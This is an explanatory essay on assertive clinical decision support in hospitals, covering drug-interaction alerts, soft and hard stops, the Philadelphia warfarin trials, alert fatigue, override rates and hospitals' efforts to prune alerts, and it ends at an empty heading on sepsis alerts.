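# Assertive decision support in medicine: reducing clinical errors while clinicians stay in charge

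## What is a clinical decision system, and what makes one assertive?

A clinical decision support system is software that gives clinicians, such as doctors, nurses and pharmacists, advice or warnings about a particular patient while they are deciding on that patient's care. The advice may concern a diagnosis, test, drug or dose. It may appear as a pop-up warning, a reminder about an overdue vaccination, a ready-made set of orders for pneumonia or a ranked list of possible diagnoses. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces these systems to the 1970s, when they connected poorly with other hospital systems, took a long time to use and were seldom used outside academic settings. Today they often run inside the electronic health record, which holds the patient's history, and the order-entry screen, where clinicians prescribe drugs and request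 tests.

Some of this software, such as an advanced language model in a browser tab, gives advice only when asked. Assertive systems show advice unasked, halt work until the clinician responds, use firm language, or block an order outright. Assertiveness is a design choice and has little to do with how sophisticated the software is, since even a two-line rule can block a prescription.

### Medical error

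Patient-safety researchers use "error" more broadly than most people do. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from a US federal health agency, counts both doing the wrong thing (an error of commission) and failing to do the right thing (an error of omission) as errors when the lapse puts the patient at risk, even if it causes no harm. Harm that results from medical care is an adverse event, and some adverse events involve no error. An error that injures no one, through luck or early detection, is a near miss. PSNet's example is a nurse who hands one patient's pills to the man in the next bed, who notices that they are not his.

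*Overview of medical errors and adverse events* separates mistakes in choosing a plan from mistakes in carrying out a sound one. For example, a doctor might choose an unsuitable drug, or choose a suitable one but type ten times the intended dose.

A diagnostic error concerns what the clinician takes the illness to be. *Framing diagnostic error* cites a broad 2009 definition by Schiff and colleagues, which covers any failure in the diagnostic process that leads to a wrong, missed or delayed diagnosis. A treatment error concerns what the clinician then does about the illness, including the drug, dose, procedure and follow-up. Either can be an error of commission or omission. In one of PSNet's cases, a middle-aged man had rectal bleeding. His physician examined only part of the bowel, found nothing and reassured him, though the bleeding went on. Twenty-two months later he had colon cancer that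 had spread to his liver. This diagnostic error was largely one of omission, which makes it hard for software to catch. There was no dangerous order for a program to intercept, so a system would have had to detect that a test was missing.

Counting errors also takes judgement, so any figure for errors "prevented" depends partly on who reviewed the records. According to PSNet, even highly trained reviewers reading the same patient records usually agree only moderately on whether an adverse event happened, and they may also disagree about whether it was preventable.

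### From patient record to warning

A doctor might begin to order trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, for a urinary infection in a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The antibiotic slows the body's breakdown of warfarin, which strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding, sometimes fatal. Checking for drug interactions like this one is among the most widespread uses of decision support.

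The system needs patient data, here a list of current medicines that includes warfarin, and a rule or a model. Sutton and colleagues describe the classic rule as an IF-THEN statement: if the patient takes warfarin and the new order is for this antibiotic, then warn. A component called the inference engine applies the rule to the patient's data. The check also needs a trigger, which is separate from the data. *Beyond the threshold* illustrates the difference with a rule about gonorrhoea, which might run for every male patient within a certain age range but produce an active alert only when the data are complete, and a passive reminder when the record lacks a sexual history. In the warfarin case, the trigger is the doctor's attempt to sign the order. A message then appears, and the doctor cancels the order, changes it or goes ahead.

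A fault anywhere in this chain can spoil the result. Sutton and colleagues describe a system that prompted doctors to vaccinate patients who had lost their spleen, since such patients are prone to serious infections. The prompt depended on the patient's formal problem list. In 71% of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy", that list did not mention it, so the system lacked the information it needed to prompt the doctor, even though the medical rule was sound. The warfarin rule would fail too if another clinic had prescribed the warfarin and nobody had added it to the patient's medication list.

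Instead of a written rule, a system may use a model that has learned patterns from earlier data. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can write advice in ordinary language, are the newest of these models. *A roadmap for medical large language models* stresses that they can work with unstructured clinical notes, which earlier rule-based systems could not. An LLM might find the warfarin mentioned in an old letter. LLMs are also less predictable than rules. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) points out that an LLM can answer the same question differently on different attempts, and that the clinician's framing of the case shapes the answer.

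### Four ways of being assertive

Assertiveness has at least four components: initiative, force, wording and timing. Designers can set each separately, and the warfarin order shows what each one changes.

Initiative is about who starts the exchange. The system acts on request if the doctor opens an interaction checker and enters both drugs, and it acts on its own initiative if the check runs automatically as the doctor signs. *Putting Meaning into Meaningful Use* argues for automatic checks, provided they trigger accurately and infrequently. The case is hard to dispute for drug pairs, because a doctor who has forgotten the interaction, or who does not know about the warfarin, has no reason to look it up. But asking also has value. Hunton and colleagues observe that a clinician who types a question has to pick out the important facts and frame the problem, whereas a tool inside the record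 can present a recommendation before the clinician has done either. They suspect that this could bypass critical thinking, which is a reasonable but unconfirmed worry.

Warnings differ in how much they obstruct the doctor's work. A passive notice, such as a line of coloured text beside the antibiotic, can be left alone while the doctor signs the order. The University of California, San Francisco chose this kind of notice for its operating rooms, according to *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases*, because a warning that demanded a response might have appeared during an emergency. An interruptive alert halts the work until the clinician deals with it. It is a soft stop if the clinician can get past it alone, by acknowledging the warning or giving a reason ("no other antibiotic will work; will test clotting in three days"). Deciding to go ahead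 despite an alert is an override. A hard stop prevents the order altogether, or lets it through only when a third party, such as a pharmacist, lifts the block.

Researchers do not use these labels consistently. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* classes an alert that needs only an acknowledgement as passive. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* calls any alert that requires a response a "hard stop", which would include many soft stops. It is safer to check whether the clinician could get past the alert without anyone else's permission than to rely on the label.

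Clinicians accept forceful alerts when the danger justifies them. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital, including 15 clinicians who receive the alerts. These clinicians wanted alerts to be more interruptive when the danger was greater, and one was content with being required to respond before moving on if the safety risk was high.

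Two alerts can have the same box and buttons but differ in wording. A suggestive message might read "This antibiotic can increase the effect of warfarin; consider an alternative." A firm one might read "Do not give this antibiotic with warfarin." *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, makes a related distinction between software that offers a clinician information and options and software that issues a specific directive. Software that issues a directive generally remains a medical device under the agency's oversight, although the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other legal criteria.

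An LLM's tone is often a by-product of the technology. Hunton and colleagues note that these models tend to give very confident-sounding answers even when their internal certainty is low. A doctor who asks a chatbot about warfarin may therefore get a very firm answer from a system that only responds when asked and cannot block any action.

Systems also differ in whether their advice arrives before or after the clinician has formed a view. The usual drug warning appears after the doctor has chosen the antibiotic, and it contradicts that choice. A different design could mark the antibiotic as unsafe when the doctor first opens the list of treatments, so the doctor might never seriously consider it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, call these AI-follow-up and AI-first assistance. Some clinicians choose to get the advice later. In interviews with trainee general practitioners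 in Germany, *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* found that participants typically worked out their own ideas before using an LLM to check or challenge them.

It is unclear whether advice puts more pressure on a clinician before or after they have formed an opinion. Early advice can shape the opinion, perhaps without the clinician noticing, while late advice has to change one they already hold. A doctor with only seconds to act cannot examine the reasons for a recommendation at either point.

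### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to be reassured when no warning appears, despite evidence to the contrary. *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to research on aviation. The FDA describes two resulting errors: following incorrect advice, and failing to act because no prompt appeared. These match the two kinds of medical error. In the warfarin case, a doctor who knows about the interaction would make the second error by failing to act on it because they saw no alert and assumed the computer had checked.

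Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose a separate name for that second error, "AI Omission Trust". They argue that it needs different remedies, because a design that makes clinicians question a recommendation cannot help when there is no recommendation. Their paper is conceptual and does not test the idea. Even so, it seems right that a system's failure to warn leaves no alert in the record, so a later investigator may see only a clinician's oversight.

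Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings, including correct ones, after seeing too many that did not matter. It depends heavily on the alerts' positive predictive value, the share that point to a real problem. Clinicians override many drug warnings, in some studies nearly all of them. A high override rate does not by itself prove carelessness, since ignoring a pointless alert is correct. But the habit carries over to alerts that matter, such as one about warfarin.

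*Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026) describes both problems on the same hospital ward. After weeks of false alarms, one nurse dismisses the third sepsis alert of the night by reflex. A less experienced colleague delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has not flagged anything. More alerts might have helped the second nurse but would have made things worse for the first.

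Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A study can measure this only if it includes both correct and incorrect warnings. If every warning is correct, a doctor who obeys them all will look excellent even if they can't tell good advice from bad, and so will a doctor who ignores every warning when all of them are wrong.

Human oversight means that a person can understand, question and overrule a system, and has the time and knowledge to do so. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the oversight provision of the European Union's AI Act, includes awareness of automation bias, correct interpretation of the output, and the power to disregard or reverse it. An override button provides only the last of these. A hard stop moves even that power from the doctor to someone who can lift the block, such as a pharmacist, so the quality of oversight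 depends on whether that person can be reached and knows enough about the patient.

### The tension

Making a decision system harder to ignore prevents more errors, but it also passes on more of the system's own mistakes. Suppose a drug checker produces 100 warnings, of which 20 are right for the patient and 80 are wrong. When the warnings are passive notices, doctors change 5 of the 20 dangerous orders and 5 of the 80 safe ones. With hard stops, those numbers rise to 19 and 60, respectively. The hard stops avert 14 more dangerous prescriptions, but they also change or delay 55 more safe treatments.

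Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences for each group of patients. If the 14 would have bled badly and the 55 got a different antibiotic that worked as well, most people would accept it. If some of the 55 had a severe infection and no good alternative, it might not be worthwhile. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions a near hard stop that did cause clinically important delays in treatment.

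Making warnings more forceful cannot by itself remove this trade-off, because it strengthens wrong warnings as well as right ones. Doing better requires either more accurate warnings or clinicians who are better at telling which ones to believe.

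## Do pop-up warnings and forced stops prevent medication errors?

In August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began two randomised trials of more forceful drug warnings about warfarin. In one, doctors had to respond to a warning before continuing, which made no detectable difference to what they prescribed. In the other, the computer came close to blocking the order. This changed prescribing substantially but delayed treatment for four patients, and the university's ethics board ended the trial early.

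### Requiring a response

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, studied orders that combined warfarin with an NSAID, a type of painkiller, such as ibuprofen, that makes bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin. They randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to see either the passive alert that came with the hospital's commercial ordering software (the control) or a custom alert that required a response (a soft stop). The trial ran for about 16 months.

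The researchers counted a warning as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug that triggered it. By that measure, 25% of the 464 soft stops and 28% of the 560 passive alerts succeeded. After statistical adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the soft stop, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.69 to 2.16. This wide range includes both a modest benefit and a fairly large harm, so the trial makes a big benefit unlikely but does not prove that the extra click was useless.

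Soft stops have done better in suicide screening. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 596 patient encounters, in which a statistical model identified patients who might be at risk of suicide and prompted the clinician to consider screening them. Clinicians who got an interruptive prompt decided to screen at an 18-fold higher rate than those who got a non-interruptive one. They documented a screening in 22% of encounters, compared with 8% at the same clinics a year earlier.

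This trial did not involve drugs, but it isolates the effect of interruption better than most drug studies because both groups got the same advice. Its results probably differ from the NSAID trial's partly because the suicide prompt raised a task the clinician might not have thought about, while the warfarin alert contradicted an order the doctor had just written. The two trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

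An interruptive alert can also improve a drug choice. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) compares two periods in outpatient care for bacterial sinusitis. The software only logged when an alert would have appeared in the first period, and showed the alert in the second. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, though most still did not get it. Clinicians typically took seven seconds to deal with the message. Because a general change in practice could also explain a before-and-after difference, the researchers tracked supportive care for sinusitis, which the alert should not have affected. It changed little (66% and 71%), which makes it more likely that the alert caused the improvement in prescribing.

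### Blocking the order

The second Philadelphia trial used the drug pair from the previous section's example, warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter, and he expected a more assertive alert to work better than the usual one. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar, Aberra and colleagues, 2010) reported the result, and *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) later described the alert in detail.

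Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part, almost all of them resident doctors. When a clinician in the intervention group ordered warfarin or the antibiotic for a patient already on the other, a window appeared with a message that the system could not process the order. The message described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A doctor ordering warfarin could get the order through by stopping the antibiotic. If a doctor was ordering the antibiotic and thought it was urgent, they had to phone the hospital pharmacy.

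Clinicians could get past the block without a pharmacist only by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. The researchers called the block a "nearly" hard stop because of this exception, which clinicians used for only seven alerts.

The control group saw no such window. Their orders went through, and a pharmacist phoned to warn them about the bleeding risk, which was already standard practice in these hospitals.

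The block produced 194 alerts involving 52 patients. After 57% of these alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the control group that would have set off the alert, which the software logged silently. After adjustment for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts to the same clinician, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block.

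The comparison slightly favors the block because the researchers counted only changes made within the first ten minutes. If a pharmacist had called after twenty minutes and persuaded the doctor to change the order, the call would not have counted as a success. The trial also did not compare the block with a milder pop-up, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from blocking the order and how much from showing an immediate on-screen warning. Still, timing alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 percentage points, especially since an on-screen warning that required a response had no measurable effect in the NSAID trial.

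The block worked best in its first three months. After that, the share of desired responses fell steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. Strom and Schinnar interpreted the decline as a sign that the alert had begun to lose its effect. This is surprising for an alert so close to a hard stop, and it suggests that clinicians learn to work around an alert even when they can't simply dismiss it.

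### Four delayed treatments

The researchers checked every month for patients whose care the alert had disrupted. They found four:

- One patient got trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole three days late.
- A critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic as preventive treatment when it was appropriate.
- One patient's warfarin was a day late.
- Another patient's warfarin was three days late.

A patient who goes without warfarin for three days may be at risk of a stroke or a blockage in the lungs. The medical records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The ethics board still judged the delays serious enough to stop the trial after about six months.

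The same board initially had the opposite ethical concern. Its members were so sure the alert would work that they questioned leaving the control group without it. They approved the study only with monthly monitoring, which revealed the delays. A hospital that had installed the alert without such monitoring would have seen fewer dangerous combinations and might well have called it a success.

The board had reason to stop the trial, since the alert disrupted care for four of 52 patients, about one in 13, which is a high rate for a safety measure. But the researchers did not establish how many bleeds the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether its benefits outweighed its harms. To find out, someone would have had to check the records of patients who received both drugs for bleeding. Because no patient was injured, another board might reasonably have let the trial continue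 until there was an answer. After the trial stopped, the hospitals kept the pharmacist's phone call. Penn Medicine notes that about 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some people who have HIV.

People in a hospital may also disagree about whether an alert like this one has succeeded. In their interviews in Boston, Khan and Schnipper found that administrators called an alert successful if it functioned as designed (as the Philadelphia block did) and helped the hospital meet regulations or respond to safety events. The clinicians who received the alerts wanted to see changes in treatment and better patient outcomes.

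### Hard stops in other hospitals

TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a 2018 review by Powers and colleagues at Yale, which covered 32 articles on hard stops. Of the 15 studies that measured how care was delivered, 11 found an improvement, as did half of the studies that measured patients' health. The reported gains included fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic-type drug reactions and fewer unnecessary MRI scans for back pain.

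Only four of the studies compared a hard stop directly with a soft one, and the hard stop did better in three. In the fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, both kinds of alert worked better than no alert, but neither worked better than the other. No study compared how often patients were harmed under the two designs, which is a serious gap because the case against hard stops is mostly that they could harm patients. Counting favourable studies is also a weak method, since hospitals have less reason to write about alerts that failed.

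The review also describes how clinicians got around the obstacles. One hospital added a hard stop to its note template to make doctors record the aim of each course of chemotherapy. Recording did not improve, and doctors said they avoided the template. In another study, researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the alert threshold. In a third, many clinicians took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this left inaccurate and contradictory notes in the record.

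In all three cases, the stop depended on what clinicians typed, and they could easily type something untrue. A stop is harder to evade when it depends on data the clinician doesn't control, such as a laboratory result or the list of drugs already dispensed. False entries also cause harm because the next doctor and the next alert will rely on them.

Clinicians sometimes accepted hard stops. Researchers credited this to involving users early, redesigning the stops repeatedly and responding quickly to complaints. One study attributed it to how rarely the stops appeared.

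### The average effect

Most decision support systems are gentler than hard stops. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) provides the best pooled estimate of their effect, combining 122 controlled trials with about 1.2 million patients. On average, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). For prescribing alone, the gain was 4.4 points. In a typical control group, about 39% of patients received the recommended care. Decision support would raise that to about 45%, so more than half would still not receive it.

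Patients' health improved much less. In the 30 trials that measured clinical results, such as reaching a blood pressure target or avoiding a bleed, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points.

The improvement also varied widely between trials. In the most successful quarter, it ranged from 10 to 62 points, and Kwan and colleagues could not explain why those systems did so well. Systems that made clinicians acknowledge the advice and record a reason for departing from it produced improvements 4.8 points larger than other systems did, but the confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 9.6. Improvements were 3.2 points larger with interruptive systems, a difference that could be due to chance.

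Neither feature remained in the final statistical model, which accounted for several characteristics at once. The comparisons are also between different trials in different hospitals, because the review excluded studies that compared designs directly. They are therefore at most weak evidence that forceful designs do better on average. Systems that let clinicians carry out the recommended action from within the alert gained an extra 4.4 points, and this estimate is more certain (confidence interval 0.9 to 7.9). Making the recommended order easy to place may help about as much as requiring clinicians to justify going against the recommendation.

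A large Italian trial illustrates what a gain of a few points means on a ward. Moja, Polo Friz and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System on Clinician Recommendations*, randomised 6,480 patients on the internal medicine wards of Vimercate Hospital, near Milan. The patients were 70 years old on average and took about nine long-term medicines each. A commercial system with 262 rules checked every patient's record for problems such as drug interactions and doses too high for failing kidneys. It generated reminders in both groups but showed them to doctors in only one. The team knew that interruptive alerts tend to work better, but chose non-interruptive messages because local doctors accepted them more readily.

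Doctors resolved 38.0% of the problems when they saw the reminders and 33.7% when they didn't. The researchers describe this as a change in practice for about 4 in 100 patients. Deaths in hospital (5.9% and 6.2%) did not differ significantly, and the median stay was eight days in both groups. The trial was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths, and most of the rules dealt with problems that rarely cause death. The same doctors treated patients in both groups, so what they learned from the reminders may have carried over to the control patients and made the effect look smaller.

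In this trial's control group, doctors dealt with a third of the problems without ever seeing a message, because they noticed them unaided or changed the treatment for some other reason. A hospital that counted every resolved reminder as a prevented error would therefore credit the software with nearly nine times its real effect. Any claim based on an alert's "acceptance rate" has the same flaw if it lacks a comparison group.

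Newer reviews look more favourable. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, published in October 2025, covers 69 studies of prescribing alerts, 58 of which reported better prescribing. Improvement was less common in the randomised trials (8 of 13) than in the other studies (50 of 56), most of which made no allowance for seasonal changes in prescribing. Only three of the randomised trials reported on patients' health. Two found a benefit, and the third was the Philadelphia trial of the nearly hard stop.

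In one of those two favourable trials, Bakker and colleagues worked with nine intensive care units in the Netherlands, which switched to a new alert system at staggered, randomly chosen times. The new system warned only about drug combinations that were high-risk for intensive care patients. *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* reports that staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations as a result, and the 2025 review adds that patients spent less time in intensive care. The gain came from better selection of alerts, without blocking any orders.

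*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review for AHRQ, the US agency that runs PSNet, reaches a similar conclusion. It rates the evidence that decision support reduces medication errors as moderate, and the evidence that it prevents injuries from drugs as low. For improved or targeted systems, it rates the evidence as moderate for both outcomes. It also notes that studies usually measure either the benefits or the harms, seldom both in the same hospital, so the net benefit is hard to estimate. The Philadelphia trial is unusual because it looked for both, although it did not count the bleeds.

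### Which errors suit a hard stop

Pop-up warnings prevent some medication errors, but usually only a few in every hundred cases. Hard stops can prevent far more, but it is hard to choose where to use them, and the severity of the error is a poor guide by itself. Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is one of the most serious common drug interactions, yet blocking the combination still caused problems because some patients needed both drugs and others could not safely wait for the one they needed.

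A hard stop suits an error when the rule has almost no valid exceptions and a delay does no harm. For example, the chemotherapy drug vincristine is usually fatal if injected into the spinal fluid, and there is no medical reason to give it that way. Blocking such an order is almost certainly right, and the doctor needs only a moment to correct the route. Duplicate laboratory tests are a milder case. One study in the Yale review found that a hard stop on unnecessary repeats saved significantly more money than a soft stop. Wrongly blocking a repeat is usually inconvenient rather than dangerous, provided the rule excludes tests that doctors repeat on purpose, such as those that track a suspected heart attack.

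Adding exceptions to a block helps only if the designers think of the right ones and the doctor notices them under pressure. The Philadelphia team included an exception for *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, yet one of the four patients whose care was disrupted missed preventive treatment with the same antibiotic. For a dangerous combination that some patients need, a soft stop or a prompt call from a pharmacist is safer, even though more bad orders will get through.

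## Why do clinicians override warnings that are right?

A soft stop prevents an error only if the clinician acts on it, and usually the clinician doesn't. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, so someone has to read the patients' records to find the ones that put patients in danger.

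### Justified and unjustified overrides

In most of these studies, pharmacists or doctors judged a set of overrides against written criteria. An override might count as justified if the patient had taken the same drugs before without trouble, or if the doctor planned to watch for side effects. The share of overrides judged justified ranged from 29% to 100%.

Much of that range comes from the type of warning. Poly and colleagues include an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, in which clinicians overrode 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of warnings about patients with weak kidneys. Reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides justified, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Clinicians therefore wrongly dismissed about 6% of all allergy warnings and 69% of all kidney warnings. A hospital that tracked only override rates would have missed this difference.

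*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that reviewers examined 289 overrides of kidney warnings and judged 85 (29%) justified, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped only briefly. Forty prescribers triggered almost half of the warnings and overrode 90.5% of those. The other prescribers, who each saw 20 or fewer, overrode 70%. This fits the idea that doctors dismiss warnings more often when they see more of them, although doctors who often prescribe these drugs may also be more confident in their own judgement.

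Elsewhere, nearly all the overrides seem to have been harmless. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts at a large teaching hospital, all of which the software classed as "very severe". Doctors overrode 88% of them, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One pair of blood thinners produced half of the alerts. The software also searched too wide a period for overlapping prescriptions and did not use patient details, such as heart-rhythm measurements, that would have ruled out some of the danger.

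These percentages depend heavily on the criteria for a justified override. Of two intensive care studies in the 2020 review, one found that none of the overrides of interaction warnings were justified, and the other found that 82% were. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, so careless judging is unlikely to explain the gap.

### How alert fatigue works

Alert fatigue has two common explanations, which call for different remedies. In the overload account, clinicians get more messages than they have time to sort, so they stop looking for the important ones. The remedy is to remove uninformative alerts. In the desensitisation account, any alert loses its effect as people get used to it, so the remedy is to retire old alerts or change how they look.

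In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both accounts on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records included about 326,000 drug warnings and 1.3 million reminders for things like vaccinations and cancer screening. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference.

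These results support the overload explanation. They give less support to desensitisation, because acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. But six reminders are a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response to prompts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The near hard stop in Philadelphia also lost some of its effect after three months. Overload doesn't easily explain why clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues' study was observational, so other differences between clinicians may explain part of the pattern.

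Almost a third of the drug warnings in this study were repeats. A doctor who decided in March that a patient needs two drugs despite the risk may see the same warning in June, and it is sensible to dismiss it again. But doing so gives the doctor practice in dismissing warnings quickly. Clinicians in the study accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, and when nearly all warnings are dismissed, a correct one is easily dismissed with the rest.

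Clinicians also wrongly override warnings for reasons other than fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues argue that a fatigued clinician can be expected to dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. If clinicians wrongly dismiss drug interaction warnings much more often than other types, they may be underestimating the danger, or the warning may explain it poorly. Cutting the number of alerts would not correct a doctor's belief that an interaction is harmless. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, though nobody has yet validated this measure.

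A correct alert can also come at a bad moment. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician described opening a chart for a specific purpose and getting a prompt about the patient's resuscitation status, but said that updating it "right then is not a priority". The prompt may be accurate and important, but the clinician closes it and may not come back to it.

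### Why a more sensitive alarm can prevent fewer errors

Clinicians judge an alarm mostly by its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are right, because they see the alerts and rarely learn what the software missed. Two other measures of an alarm's accuracy are sensitivity, the share of dangerous orders that set it off, and specificity, the share of safe orders that do not.

Here is an invented example. Suppose doctors write 1,000 orders, of which 20 are dangerous, and the hospital can choose between two alarms.

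| | Alarm A | Alarm B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 99% |
| Correct alerts (20 dangerous orders) | 16 | 12 |
| False alerts (980 safe orders) | 98 | about 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 55% |
| Share of alerts that clinicians heed (assumed) | 10% | 60% |
| Dangerous orders prevented | 1.6 | 7.2 |

Alarm A catches more of the dangerous orders than alarm B and correctly gives no alert for 90% of the safe ones, yet 86% of its alerts are false. Safe orders outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts. If clinicians respond by ignoring most of alarm A's alerts, alarm B prevents more than four times as many errors.

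This conclusion depends on the assumed response rates. Alarm A would prevent as many errors as alarm B if clinicians heeded 45% of its alerts, and more if they heeded a larger share. Alarm B also misses eight dangerous orders, compared with four for alarm A, which matters if clinicians assume an order is safe when no alert appears. For an error that is nearly always fatal, a hospital might reasonably accept more false alerts. Khan and Schnipper similarly suggest that an alert's sensitivity should be in proportion to how critical the problem is.

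Positive predictive value also depends on how common dangerous orders are in a given setting. If 200 of the 1,000 orders were dangerous, alarm A would produce 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so two-thirds of its alerts would be correct. The same software can therefore be useful in intensive care but a nuisance in an outpatient clinic.

### Hospitals that cut their alerts

Hospitals often add alerts in response to accidents, and the alerts accumulate. Managers at Indiana University Health, a system of 16 hospitals, used to investigate each harmful event and add an alert to prevent a repeat. By May 2017 the software was producing 2.5 million alerts a month and clinicians were ignoring more than 90% of them, according to Relias Media's *Hospital Sharply Reduces CDS Alerts to Address Clinician Concerns*. The hospital system then deleted more than 100 rules over eight months. Alerts fell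 below 800,000 a month, and the share that clinicians ignored fell to about 75%.

These figures imply that clinicians followed at most 250,000 alerts a month before the hospitals removed rules and at most 200,000 afterward. The percentage may have improved only because the most ignored alerts were gone. Safety staff watched for harmful events and noted no significant increase, but the hospitals moved too quickly to measure the effect of removing each rule.

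A hospital group in Singapore reported a larger improvement. It cut interruptive alerts from about 297,000 a month in 2018 to 120,000 in 2021, and the share that staff acted on rose from 8% to 54.7% (Ng, Kansal and colleagues, 2023, *Optimizing Best Practice Advisory alerts in electronic medical records*). Most of the work went into seven alerts. For example, prompts to review patients' allergies had been going to nurses, who had no authority to update the allergy record, and to doctors ordering blood tests. The team limited these prompts to people who could act on them and to orders for medicines. It also switched off an alert prompting doctors to record a resuscitation status for every new inpatient.

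The true rise was probably smaller. Those seven alerts made up about four-fifths of the total in 2018, and Ng and colleagues report that staff acted on 32.6% of them. Those responses alone would put the overall share at 26% or more, so the 8% figure can't be right unless "action" meant something different in the two counts. A rise from 26% to 55% would still double the share.

The Singapore team checked only partly for patient harm. It found no reported case of the changes contributing to permanent harm. It also tracked urinary infections from catheters, because it had removed an alert that prompted doctors to take catheters out. The infection rate rose from 3.39 to 4.26 per 1,000 catheter-days in intensive care, and from 2.68 to 3.57 in the group's community hospital. Both increases could be due to chance, and the pandemic may have affected the 2021 figures, but the data are too imprecise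 to rule out harm. Nobody searched patients' notes for milder injuries or checked whether clinicians who accepted an alert then did what it recommended.

Cutting alerts can also make care worse if nothing replaces them. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes a pop-up at the University of Rochester's hospitals that prompted staff to order infection precautions for patients with possible COVID. It appeared about 8,200 times a week, but only 23% of admitted patients with symptoms had the precautions ordered. When the team raised the trigger from one symptom to two, alerts fell, but so did the share of patients with precautions ordered, to 14%. The team then removed the pop-up and had the software add the precautions automatically when a doctor ordered a COVID test for a patient with symptoms, and the share rose to 61%. The study did not measure whether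 fewer people caught COVID in hospital.

Another approach is to keep the alerts but rank them by severity, so that the most dangerous ones look different from the rest. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues, using data from 2004. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe interaction warnings at the hospital that ranked them, and 34% at the one that did not. But the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and a hard stop would also produce 100% acceptance, so the result may not show that the ranking persuaded anyone.

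The best evidence for pruning is still the randomised Dutch trial of better-chosen alerts in intensive care, described in the previous section.

### Sepsis alerts

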